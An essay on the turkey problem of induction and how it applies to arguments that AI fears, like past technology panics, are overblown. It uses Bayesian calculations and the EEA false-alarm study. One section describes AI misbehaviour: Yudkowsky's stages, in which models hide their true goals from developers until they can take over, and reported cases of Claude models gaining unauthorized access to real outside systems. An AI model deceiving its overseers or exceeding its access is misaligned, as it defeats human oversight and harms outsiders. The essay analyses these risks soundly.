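# Taleb's Turkey and the Argument from Past Technology Panics in the AI Risk Debate

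## Russell's chicken, Taleb's turkey and why their records misled them

The turkey problem is a thought experiment about learning from experience. A farmer feeds a turkey every day, the turkey comes to expect food and kindness from people, and just before Thanksgiving the farmer kills it. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader who writes on probability, made the story famous in 2007. The name now refers to the general mistake of taking a long safe record as evidence of safety without knowing the process that produced it. People use the story in many disputes about risk. In the dispute over artificial intelligence, they use it against skeptics who point to overblown fears about earlier technologies. Taleb's turkey descends from Bertrand Russell's chicken, which illustrates a much older problem in philosophy.

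Induction is inferring what will happen, or what holds in general, from cases already observed, as when people infer that the next loaf of bread will nourish them because bread always has. In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies this step. *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents Hume's argument as a dilemma. Every such inference seems to assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic alone cannot establish this assumption, because one can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from experience to the future already assumes it. Hume concluded that people make these inferences from habit rather than reason, and he thought this instinct might serve them better than reasoning would.

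### From the chicken to the turkey

Russell (1912), in *The Problems of Philosophy*, explained Hume's problem of induction to general readers. His chapter *On Induction* begins with the sunrise, which everyone expects tomorrow because the sun has always risen before, then turns to animals. A horse resists leaving its usual road, and farm animals expect food when they see the person who usually brings it. Russell gives the chicken one sentence, in which the man who has fed it all its life "at last wrings its neck instead", and says the bird would have done better with "more refined views" of how uniform nature is.

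Russell used the chicken to distinguish the fact that repetition causes animals and people to expect more of the same from the question of whether it gives them a good reason to. As far as instinct goes, a person who expects the sun to rise may be no better placed than the chicken. Russell also considered the objection that people do have experience of the future, because the future has always turned out to resemble the past. He replied that they have experience only of "past futures", and that the question is whether future ones will resemble them.

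Russell did not give up induction because of this. He held that the more often two things occur together, the more probable it becomes that they will do so again, and that this probability can approach certainty but never reach it. He used the chicken to show why it never does. He thought that a man who had seen many white swans and judged it probable that all swans were white might be reasoning soundly, even though black swans exist, because a probability is always relative to the available data. Learning that color varies a good deal within many species would change the man's estimate, but it would not show that he had made a mistake in reasoning. Russell also held that experience can neither prove nor refute the principle of induction, and that people must accept it on its own merits or give up every expectation they have.

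The chicken had become a turkey years before Taleb wrote about it. In the third edition of *What Is This Thing Called Science?*, a textbook on the philosophy of science, Chalmers (1999) describes a turkey that was fed at 9 am on its first morning at the farm. After several weeks it concluded that it was always fed at 9 am, and on Christmas Eve the farmer cut its throat. Chalmers reports that others attribute the example to Russell, but Russell's version has a chicken and mentions neither a feeding hour nor Christmas. In *The Black Swan* (2007), Taleb credits Russell and jokes in a footnote that the turkey is an improved North American version of the chicken.

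Taleb also considers the consequences of the mistake. Russell's chicken is wrong about the next day, but Taleb's turkey also grows more confident with every feeding as the slaughter approaches, so that its feeling of safety "reached its maximum" just when the danger was greatest. He suggests that the turkey's experience may have had negative value, since it left the bird more trusting than it would have been with no experience at all. Taleb calls a rare, consequential event that the victim did not expect a Black Swan, and he observes that day 1,001 is one for the turkey but not for the butcher, who knows it is coming. The surprise therefore comes from the turkey's ignorance, and better knowledge could remove it.

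Taleb also adds that a single event can outweigh the whole record before it. In his account, in the summer of 1982 large American banks lost nearly everything they had ever earned, because the South and Central American countries they had been lending to all defaulted at once. The banks could not have measured this risk from their decades of steady profit. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008), an essay on the limits of statistics, describes a derivatives portfolio exposed to British interest rates in which one day, when the European Monetary System broke down, accounted for close to 99% of the variation over twenty years.

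Quantities of this kind have fat tails, meaning that very rare and very large events make up much of the total. *The Epistemic Landscape* (2020) points out that a fat-tailed quantity can look like a thin-tailed one, such as height, until the rare event occurs.

Taleb calls the thin-tailed domain Mediocristan and the fat-tailed one Extremistan. If the heaviest person imaginable joins a thousand people in a stadium, their total weight rises by about half a percent. If Bill Gates joins them, he holds around 99.9% of the total wealth. A hundred measurements give a good idea of average height, but an average of wealth can depend on whether one particular person is in the sample. Rare events also provide few observations, so most histories of a process prone to disaster will contain no disaster. Taleb roughly estimates that one needs some 3,000 days of data to estimate the frequency of an event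 that happens once in 1,000 days, and 15,000 or more for one that happens once in 5,000.

The turkey story conflates two ways a long, quiet record can mislead. A market crash may be an extreme draw from a process that has not changed, in which case more data of the same kind would eventually reveal the fat tail. The farmer planned the slaughter from the beginning, so it was not a random draw, and no number of additional feedings would have revealed the plan.

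### What a thousand feedings are worth

A small calculation makes this exact. Suppose that on its first morning the turkey considers two hypotheses. On one, the farmer keeps it as a pet and will go on feeding it. On the other, the farmer will feed it for 1,000 days and slaughter it on day 1,001. The turkey gives the two even odds. Bayes' rule then fixes what the odds should be once the evidence is in:

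posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The probability of 1,000 feedings in a row is 1 whether the farmer keeps pets or is waiting for day 1,001, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. On the evening of day 1,000, the turkey should still think it has an even chance of dying in the morning. If it had started at 99 to 1 in favor of being a pet, it would still be at 99 to 1.

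This is a slightly milder judgment than Taleb's remark about the negative value of experience. The feedings give the bird no evidence for one of these two hypotheses over the other, and the harm comes from its treating each feeding as a good sign.

The result also depends on the killing having a fixed date. Suppose instead that a farmer who means to kill the turkey is equally likely to do so on any of the first 2,000 days, and that the turkey again starts at even odds. A pet is certain to survive the first 1,000 days, while a turkey meant for the table has a one-half chance. The likelihood ratio is now 2 in favor of the pet hypothesis, and its probability rises from one half to two thirds, so the record is real evidence of safety. But even though the turkey has made no mistake in its reasoning, its chance of dying the next day has also risen, from 1 in 4,000 on the first morning to 1 in 3,000,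 because a farmer who intends to kill it has fewer days left in which to do so.

The turkey of the usual telling does not compare hypotheses. It counts. The classic formula for counting is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. After s successes in n trials, the next trial succeeds with probability

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After 1,000 feedings in 1,000 days, the formula gives a probability of 1001/1002, or about 99.9%, that the bird will be fed tomorrow. It assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance p of success and that, before the first trial, all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After n successes and no failures, the probability density for p is (n + 1)pⁿ, and the average of p is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

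The same assumptions give a much lower probability for a long run. The probability of m further successes in a row is the average of pᵐ, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 feedings, a turkey that applies the rule correctly is therefore nearly certain of its next meal, but it puts the chance of another 1,000 in a row at 1001/2001, just over half.

Laplace warned that an event that depends on a long series of very probable events may be very improbable. In his example, a report passed along a chain of twenty witnesses, each reliable nine times in ten, has a probability of less than one eighth. If the turkey's daily chance of being fed stayed fixed at 1001/1002, its chance of another 1,000 feedings would be about 37%. The rule of succession gives a higher figure because each further feeding would raise the estimate for later ones.

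Even the cautious figure is irrelevant if the farmer has set a date for the slaughter. The chance of a feeding is then 1 for a thousand days and 0 afterwards, and no single value of p describes both periods. City AM's *Risk savvy*, a piece on a book by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, retells his version of the story, in which the turkey understands basic probability theory. After 100 days the turkey is almost certain that the farmer's arrival means food. Its arithmetic is correct, but it is by then the middle of December, and its model leaves out Christmas.

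Laplace recognized that a count of past events leaves out what is known about their cause. From 5,000 years of sunrises he calculated odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day, but he added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. Knowing why the farmer fed it, by contrast, would have made the turkey less confident that the feeding would continue.

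### The missing explanation

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) that the usual moral of the story, that repeated observations cannot justify a prediction, is true but does not go far enough. In his view, no one can extrapolate from observations alone. To conclude from the farmer's past visits that he would come again, the chicken must already have had some idea of why he came, perhaps that he was fond of chickens. If it had guessed that he was fattening them for slaughter, it would have drawn a different conclusion from the same visits.

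Deutsch then supposes that the farmer one day starts bringing more food than usual. If the farmer is benevolent, he has grown fonder of his chickens and they have even less to worry about. If he is fattening them up, slaughter is close. The same observation supports opposite predictions, depending on how one explains why the farmer feeds them.

Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion by criticizing a common textbook standard for good induction, which asks for many observations under a wide variety of conditions. He objects that nobody can tell which conditions need varying without some prior knowledge of the subject. An experimenter heating metals needs to vary the kind of metal but not the color of their socks. On a turkey farm the date matters, but a turkey that doesn't know about Christmas has no reason to consider it. Taleb describes a statistical counterpart that he calls the inverse problem,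 in which many different probability distributions can fit the same set of events but extrapolate differently beyond them.

Deutsch draws a much larger conclusion, that induction is a fiction and that science proceeds by guessing explanations and criticizing them, as the philosopher Karl Popper held. Many philosophers and statisticians would not go so far, and his diagnosis of the chicken does not depend on it. In the calculation above, the explanations are the hypotheses, and the turkey has made no observation that is more likely under one than the other. Extra food could be such an observation. Suppose that a farmer who is fattening a bird increases its ration with probability 0.9 and a pet owner does so with probability 0.1. If a thousand ordinary buckets of corn have left the odds even, one larger bucket moves them to nine to one in favor of slaughter. But this works only if the turkey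 has already thought of fattening, because Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that the bird never considered.

### How far the story reaches

A pet turkey that lives through the same thousand days becomes just as confident, and it is right. The sun's record of rising and bread's record of nourishing people are also unbroken. If the story discredited all long safe records, it would discredit these too, and people would have no grounds for trusting their food. Taleb does not reject all such records. When asked how someone so alert to risk can cross the street, he replies in *The Black Swan* that he objects only to crossing it blindfolded. He trusts observation in Mediocristan, provided that one really knows one is there.

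When it is unclear whether something is safe, Taleb puts the burden of proof on those who say it is. Nobody needs evidence that a gun is loaded to refuse to play Russian roulette. That is sensible advice when a mistake would be ruinous, but it does not make the gun more likely to be loaded, and the turkey's death does not make any other record more likely to end badly. The turkey story shows that a record can mislead, but the storyteller put the butcher in it, and the audience knows about him from the start. To show that an actual record is misleading, one needs separate reasons to think that the process behind it resembles the one on the farm.

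## The argument from past panics and the turkey reply in the AI debate

People use the turkey to answer two different inferences about AI, which they often confuse. The first is that past fears about trains and electricity proved overblown, so fears about AI probably will too. The second is that companies have released one AI system after another without a catastrophe, so the next system will probably be safe as well. Both extrapolate from a run of good outcomes, but the turkey is a much better answer to the second.

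### From other technologies to AI

In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of his firm, a16z. He argues that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting and cars to radio and the internet, has set off a moral panic, a contagious fear that the technology will destroy the world or society. As evidence, he cites the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper clippings of such fears. He adds that the current panic about AI is not the first.

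Andreessen does not treat this pattern as proof. He concedes that many technologies have had bad outcomes, and that a panic does not mean there is nothing to worry about. He argues separately against the fear that AI will kill everyone. He says that AI is code that people build and control, and that evolution has not primed it to fight for survival, so he considers it a "category error" to think it might decide to kill people. He uses the history mostly to explain why people would be frightened if the danger were not real. He relies on it more when he writes about jobs, since people have predicted mass unemployment from machines for hundreds of years and, in his words, "it never happens". Even there he explains why, arguing that higher productivity lowers prices and that people spend what they save on new things that other people have to make.

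Yann LeCun, then at Meta, used the history more directly later that month, when he argued in Toronto against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* lists Melanie Mitchell on his side and Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio on the other. LeCun said that Socrates had opposed writing because he thought people would lose their memory, and that the Catholic Church had opposed the printing press. He too cited the Pessimists Archive, and recalled an old fear that train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometers an hour.

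Bengio objected that AI differs from earlier technologies because it could design and produce improved copies of itself. LeCun replied that people had said the same about computers fifty years before. But the computers of the 1970s could not design their own successors, and an earlier mistake about them does not settle whether AI can. LeCun also had a reason that did not depend on history. In a pre-debate interview published by The Hub, he called AI safety an engineering problem like turbojet safety, and said that demanding a solution before anyone had invented human-level AI was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930.

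Sarah Guo, who founded the venture capital firm Conviction, gave a shorter version of the argument in December 2024 on *The A.I. Revolution*, a panel at the New York Times's DealBook Summit. She called the fear of AI typical of the history of technology, and said people had once thought trains, electricity and much else would mean "the end of the world".

Writers were still making the argument in the autumn of 2026. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, calls the history of technology "littered with apocalyptic warnings". Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, recommends history as a guide to times that feel unprecedented. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, gives an example closer to AI, in which newspapers of the 1940s called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster" and warned that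 the machines might soon be in control.

Written out, the argument from past panics has two premises and a conclusion.

1. People have usually overestimated the dangers of new technologies.
2. AI is a new technology.
3. So people are probably overestimating the dangers of AI.

The word "usually" makes the argument probabilistic, so one counterexample does not refute it. Its strength depends on whether the cases behind the first premise are a fair sample and whether AI is a typical new technology in the respects that make a technology dangerous. Critics who see survivorship bias in the list of cases deny that the sample is fair. Even if the conclusion is true, the risk could still be large. If people put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% and the true figure were 2%, they would be overestimating it fivefold, but 2% would still be a very large risk.

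The political scientist John Mueller lists failed forecasts, most of them about war. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, quotes H. G. Wells on the approaching end of life and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who declared in 1979 that nothing could prevent a nuclear world war. Mueller complains that people who now give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade are more careful than Morgenthau, because if everyone is still alive in ten years, they can say they were 90% right.

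A forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade is hard to refute. Surviving the decade has a probability of 1 if there is no danger and 0.9 if the forecast is correct, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1 in favor of no danger. Any forecast of an unlikely event is hard to refute for the same reason, including the ones people rely on when they buy fire insurance. The small ratio also weakens the skeptic's argument, because ten safe years would be only slight evidence that the 10% was too high.

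### From AI's record to its future

On the same panel as Guo, the moderator, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, described a different reason for doubt. He said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because people were discounting their predictions as "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Roose was reporting how people react, and he did not say that they were right to. The inference he described has this form:

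1. No AI system so far has caused a catastrophe.
2. Future systems will resemble past ones in whatever has kept them from causing one.
3. So future systems will probably not cause a catastrophe either.

People who reason this way seldom state the second premise, though the inference depends on it. The argument doesn't rely on trains or printing presses, so someone could reject everything LeCun said about them and still find it persuasive. Today's AI developed from early computers, which makes them better evidence about it than the printing press, but they had few of the abilities that now worry people.

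Talk of crying wolf also raises the question of whose forecasts have been better, and the historian Rutger Bregman thinks those who gave the warnings have the better record. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) says that for ten years a small group of experts made predictions that sounded insane and came true, while critics kept announcing that AI would not get any better. His argument is also an induction from a track record. Predictions of rapid progress have come true, and someone who forecasts progress well may also understand the dangers, but none of the successful predictions so far was of a catastrophe.

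### Yudkowsky's Ponzi scheme

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent proponent of the view that advanced AI would kill everyone, answered the inference from AI's record with a parable in 2024. *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* presents a spokesperson for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated who tells a crowd that everyone who invested with Bernie Bankman has received 144% of their money back after two years, and that new investors will too. The Spokesperson calls this a purely empirical prediction and dismisses any talk of Bankman's motives as theory. The Epistemologist replies that nobody has observed the future payouts, or that past payouts lead to future ones, so that step is also a theory. The Epistemologist also notices that the figures cover only the investors who took their money out.

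Bankman may be earning an honest 20% a year, or he may be running a Ponzi scheme, paying early investors promptly with later investors' money so that more people will invest. The payouts would look the same in either case, so, like the turkey's feedings, they don't change the odds that he is honest.

The Spokesperson then objects that the suspicion is unfalsifiable because the Epistemologist cannot say when the scheme will collapse. Andreessen similarly asks in the a16z essay what would falsify the belief that AI will kill people, and how anyone would know that the danger was near. The Epistemologist answers that if the chance of a collapse within two years is 50%, saying 0% is no more scientific just because a collapse would prove it wrong. A single tails would refute the belief that a coin always lands heads, but that is no reason to believe it of every coin.

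This deals with the complaint about timing, but it only partly answers Andreessen. The payouts don't support a theory that predicts they will continue until the day they stop, so anyone who holds that theory needs other evidence. The Epistemologist's evidence is that reliable returns of 20% a year are extremely hard to achieve, and that it is not unusual for someone to pay out a little money in the hope of getting more. The Epistemologist then says that the turkey's fate is only "a problem with being a turkey", not a difficulty for anyone who reasons about the wider world.

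Yudkowsky does not reject simple extrapolation altogether. If every measurement of an electron's mass for a century has given the same value, the Epistemologist would predict that value for next year, because the electron has no known parts and nothing else known suggests a different answer. Bankman's finances and AI models both have many parts.

The parable then turns to AI. Someone proposes to lift a worldwide ban on advanced models because existing ones have been pleasant and have not wiped anyone out. Another character, the Listener, explains why nobody should accept this by sketching five stages that AI might go through, and admits to oversimplifying a great deal:

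1. Models are too weak to consider whether to harm humanity, and there is probably little behind their good behavior that would contradict it.
2. Models can think about wiping out humanity and talk openly about foolish plans for it. The example is Sydney, the early persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Companies then train the models to stop saying such things.
3. Models have more coherent goals, but training may still remove the goals that lead them to announce that they want to take over.
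4. Models know what their developers want to see and show it to them, so training no longer reaches their real goals.
5. Models calculate that they would win, and they kill everyone.

A record of only whether the models behaved well would look much the same at the first stage, when the models can do little harm, as at the fourth, when they are waiting. Answering "no" each time to the question "Has a superintelligence tried to destroy us yet?" would not distinguish these stages from each other, or either of them from a world in which the models are harmless.

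Yudkowsky does not show that AI will pass through these stages, and some readers object that no real skeptic argues as crudely as the Spokesperson. The analogy is also weakest in supporting the Epistemologist's most confident claims. People can judge Bankman by what they know about fraud, including how rarely anyone earns 20% every year, but nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent systems. The parable gives a good reason not to infer a safe future from a quiet record, but the case for danger has to come from arguments about how such systems would behave.

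### Who the turkey is

Andreessen published the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023, a few months after his essay on AI. In it he lists problems that technology has solved, such as hunger with the Green Revolution and cold with indoor heating, and concludes that people can invent a technology for any real problem. The writer Ralph Burton replies in *Marc Andreessen's Turkey-Optimist Manifesto* that Andreessen "reasons like a turkey" because he counts successes without explaining them.

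Burton accepts induction when it rests on a known mechanism. People rightly expect a new piece of copper to conduct electricity, he says, because they know how copper conducts. He credits this account of good induction to David Deutsch, although Deutsch denies that induction exists. The printing press, penicillin and AI are all called inventions, but Burton thinks they have no mechanism in common, so the success of one proves nothing about the next.

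Burton's objection to Andreessen's list is serious, but it differs from the turkey objection. The turkey's feedings had a common cause, the farmer's plan to fatten it, but the turkey was wrong about what that cause was. Burton argues that the inventions have no common cause at all, which is an overstatement. Inventors, customers and regulators find and fix faults in most technologies, and if they do the same for AI, past successes are some evidence about it. The two sides disagree partly about whether people can find and fix AI's faults in time.

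*Guess who's the turkey this Thanksgiving* (2026), by the cartoonist Nick Anderson, uses even less of the original story. The turkey is mankind, and the glimmer of AI has it "rushing to its own slaughter".

Setting out the parts of the story side by side shows where the analogy holds.

| In the story | In the inference from AI's own record | In the inference from other technologies |
|---|---|---|
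| The turkey | People who judge future AI by how AI has behaved so far | People who judge AI by how earlier technologies turned out |
| A feeding | The release of an AI system that causes no catastrophe | A technology that people feared and that turned out well |
| The farmer | Whatever has kept AI systems from causing a catastrophe | Nothing in particular |
| The slaughter | A catastrophe that a later AI system causes | A catastrophe that AI causes |

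The turkey story closely fits AI's own record. The farmer matters to the story because his reasons for feeding the bird determine what happens next, so his counterpart in AI is the reason systems have done no catastrophic harm, not the companies that release them. Perhaps training has given the systems good goals, or people are guarding them well, or they are not yet able to do much damage. All three explanations are consistent with the record, but they lead to different predictions about a much more capable system.

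Even here the analogy is imperfect. The turkey cannot question the farmer, while developers can test a model under many conditions and examine its internal workings. The turkey also has the same farmer throughout, but companies keep training new models, so people may be dealing with a slightly different one every few months.

The turkey's feedings all come from one farmer, but no such common cause connects the outcomes of earlier technologies to the outcome of AI. Whatever allowed train passengers to breathe at 50 kilometers an hour has no bearing on the goals of an AI model, and neither does the history of the printing press. Arguing from past panics is therefore like a turkey judging its farmer by how people in other villages treated their horses and dogs. This evidence is weak, and how weak depends on how much the villages have in common. Taleb's turkey makes a different mistake, because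 it has plenty of evidence about the right farmer and misreads it. Against LeCun and Guo, then, the turkey story supports only the general point that a record needs an explanation before anyone can project it forward.

### Why AI has been safe so far

Whether AI's record supports predictions about stronger systems depends on what explains that record, which evaluators have begun to examine. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of the catastrophic risks from its own systems. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the section on misalignment, the possibility that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk had been low as of July. They attributed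 this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards and alignment training. They also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal account, so it is an informed opinion about the cause of the record, not a measurement of it.

If they are right, the quiet record is very little evidence about what the models would do with more power. Suppose a model with catastrophic goals would have had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over the past year. The probability of a quiet year is then 1 if the model is harmless and 0.98 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.02, so someone who began at even odds should move from 50% to about 50.5% in favor of harmlessness. If the chance of catastrophe had been 50%, the same quiet year would have moved them to two thirds. If the model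 was deliberately waiting to act, as in Yudkowsky's fourth stage, the ratio would be 1 however capable it was.

A record that depends on models being weak also lasts only while they stay weak. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities models need for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Earlier that month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Bengio had raised the ability to do AI research in Toronto three years earlier, and LeCun had replied by citing the history of computers.

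Unlike the Spokesperson, Anthropic does not argue from past experience alone. Its *Risk Report* (2026) gives four grounds for thinking that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how the company trained the models in question, and direct tests of their alignment. Among the limitations, Anthropic includes the possibility that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which is the turkey's problem.

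Unlike the turkey's run of daily feedings, AI's record already has exceptions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' real systems, during tests that their instructions wrongly described as simulations. These incidents were far from catastrophic, so they would not appear in a record of whether AI has ended the world, but they would appear in a record of whether models have always kept within bounds. The second record may be more informative, because models with different goals are more likely to differ in small misdeeds than in whether they have already ended the world.

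Unlike Taleb's turkey, Anthropic has not grown more confident of safety with time. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk from misaligned models "very low". By August 2026, after ten more months without a catastrophe, the company had raised its rating to "low".

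## What a list of false alarms can show about the next technology

One way to judge the argument from past panics is to grant its assumptions and see how much follows. Suppose a skeptic has a list of 30 technology scares, the list is a fair sample, none of the technologies caused a catastrophe, and AI is one more draw from the same class. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, that the next technology will cause a catastrophe.

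The rule in effect adds one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad outcome to the record before taking the average. Statisticians often use the Jeffreys prior instead, which adds half of each. With no catastrophes in 30 cases, it gives 0.5/31, or about 1.6%. We can also ask how high the chance of catastrophe could be before the clean record became surprising. If that chance is p for each technology, the probability of 30 harmless ones in a row is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%.

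A longer list lowers all three figures, roughly in proportion to its length.

| Scares on the list, none catastrophic | Rule of succession | Jeffreys prior | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.3% |

These numbers illustrate the inference but don't estimate the risk from AI, since the list is invented and people disagree about whether AI belongs in such a class. Thirty clean cases would count heavily against someone who gave every new technology a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, but only a little against someone who said 2%, because at that rate a clean record is still more likely than not. Even after 30 clean cases, the rule of succession gives a 49% chance that at least one of the next 30 technologies would be catastrophic.

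A skeptic would probably have to count more than technologies to get from 30 scares to 1,000. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* discusses an argument by Ryan Briggs, who points to the many people who have predicted that gods would end the world and have been wrong so far. Adding enough of these prophecies would cut the 3% to 0.1% without adding any evidence about technology. One reply to Briggs is that modern arguments for such risks are much more sophisticated than the old ones, which implies that the prophecies belong in a different class.

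### Which fears get onto the list

People who compile lists of panics usually look for fears that proved unfounded. Andreessen and LeCun both cited the Pessimists Archive, whose old clippings are interesting mainly because they now look foolish. Critics say arguing from such lists is survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions from a sample already filtered by outcome. Fire, printing and trains make good examples of needless fear because people still use them, but a list chosen this way would leave out passenger airships, which people rightly thought too dangerous.

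Choosing only false alarms can remove a list's value as evidence. Suppose one hypothesis is that a tenth of feared technologies turn out as badly as people feared, and another is that only one in a thousand does. If someone picks 30 at random and none turned out that badly, that result is about 23 times more probable on the second hypothesis. But if the compiler accepts only fears that failed, the list will contain 30 false alarms on either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the list is no evidence about how often such fears come true.

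People who argue that we should worry less about AI often cite coffee. Monarchs once feared coffeehouses as breeding grounds for revolution, and coffee is now an ordinary drink. Critics answer that one mistaken fear shows only that fears are sometimes mistaken. They can just as easily name dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded gasoline. For the coffee example to be much evidence about AI, someone would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers.

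The fear of coffeehouses was partly justified, since revolutionaries did organize in them, including in France. Textile machines did put textile workers out of work, and Socrates was at least partly right that people who relied on writing would memorize less. Most people now think the benefits of these changes outweighed the harms, but that doesn't mean the predicted harms never happened.

People who worry about AI sometimes argue from single examples too, as some critics of the coffee argument admit. In one popular example, as Bostrom tells it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the physicist Ernest Rutherford gave a speech in 1933 dismissing the idea of extracting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in the newspaper, went for a walk in annoyance, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has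 used the story to warn against certainty that superintelligent AI is impossible. The story counts against complete certainty, but scientists have also correctly said that perpetual motion is impossible.

### Checking 88 alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner tried to replace such examples with a count in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases in health and the environment that someone had called a false alarm. Most of the cases came from a few works.

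They then checked each case against reviews by international scientific bodies or, where there were none, against national reviews and journal articles. A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
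|---|---|---|
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

One of the four was the American swine flu program of 1976. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey had caught a new strain similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One reason for alarm was that every previous new strain of flu had caused a major epidemic, but this one didn't. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the program over a possible link to a rare neurological disease. Ford's advisers had made the same kind of inference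 as the turkey, but it led them to expect a disaster that didn't happen.

The definition of a false alarm covers only fears that led to regulation, so four out of 88 is not the share of fears that proved groundless. The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism, which large studies did not find, counts as an unregulated alarm. If all 11 unregulated alarms were groundless, the total would rise to 15. If the 32 undecided cases also turned out to be harmless, it would be 47, or just over half. Somebody had already singled out all 88 cases as false alarms, so the proportion of groundless fears among all warnings could well be lower.

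Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized an earlier version of the study for calling highly uncertain risks "real" when no one had demonstrated any harm. He objected, for instance, that it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Such criteria could explain why the study found so few false positives. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they stand by their main finding. Cox's criticism makes the figure of four unreliable, but it is harder to dispute that some of the supposed false alarms on the list were real risks, such as damage to the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke.

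Selection therefore seriously weakens the claim that people usually exaggerate the dangers of technology, but it weakens the claim that no technology has ever wiped out humanity much less. Putting tobacco and leaded gasoline back on the list adds two very harmful products, but no extinctions. A skeptic can retreat to the narrower claim about extinction, but it then matters how many of the listed technologies anyone had seriously expected to cause one.

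### What people were afraid of

Sarah Guo gives trains and electricity as examples of technologies that people thought would end the world, but there is little sign that anyone credible expected either to cause human extinction. Victorian doctors speculated that the speed and jolting of trains could injure the brain and drive passengers mad, and newspapers spread alarm about railway madmen, but a violent passenger would have endangered only one carriage. Fears of electricity were often reasonable. In 1889 New Yorkers saw the lineman John Feeks die in a tangle of overhead wires, and after a series of such accidents people demanded that companies bury the wires.

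The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, did provoke a fear of human extinction. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that built it, answered that physicists had examined the possibility and found no danger. Their analysis gave people a good reason to dismiss the fear before the machine was switched on, without relying on the record of earlier panics.

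Y2K raises a different problem. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and people feared that computers would fail when 1999 became 2000. Programmers worked on the bug for more than a decade, governments spent billions, and the United States and Russia cooperated to keep a glitch in their warning systems from starting a nuclear war. The new year then began with little trouble.

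The quiet night of Y2K is consistent with either a serious bug that programmers fixed or a minor one that people had exaggerated. Telling which it was would require comparing repaired systems with similar ones that were left alone. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, Y2K was a candidate for the European Environment Agency's later work on false alarms, but it is not among Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases. If the repairs did prevent a disaster, counting Y2K as a false alarm would encourage people to skip repairs next time.

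Ben Landau-Taylor gives the skeptic a more relevant list in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He looks for popular fears that technology would destroy civilization and finds none before the First World War. The closest is the Victorian "coal question", the worry that industrial civilization would end when the coal ran out, which interested intellectuals but made little impression on the public. After 1918 he finds one such fear after another. People feared ever deadlier weapons, then nuclear explosions, radioactive fallout and nuclear winter. They also feared overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, global warming and, most recently, AI.

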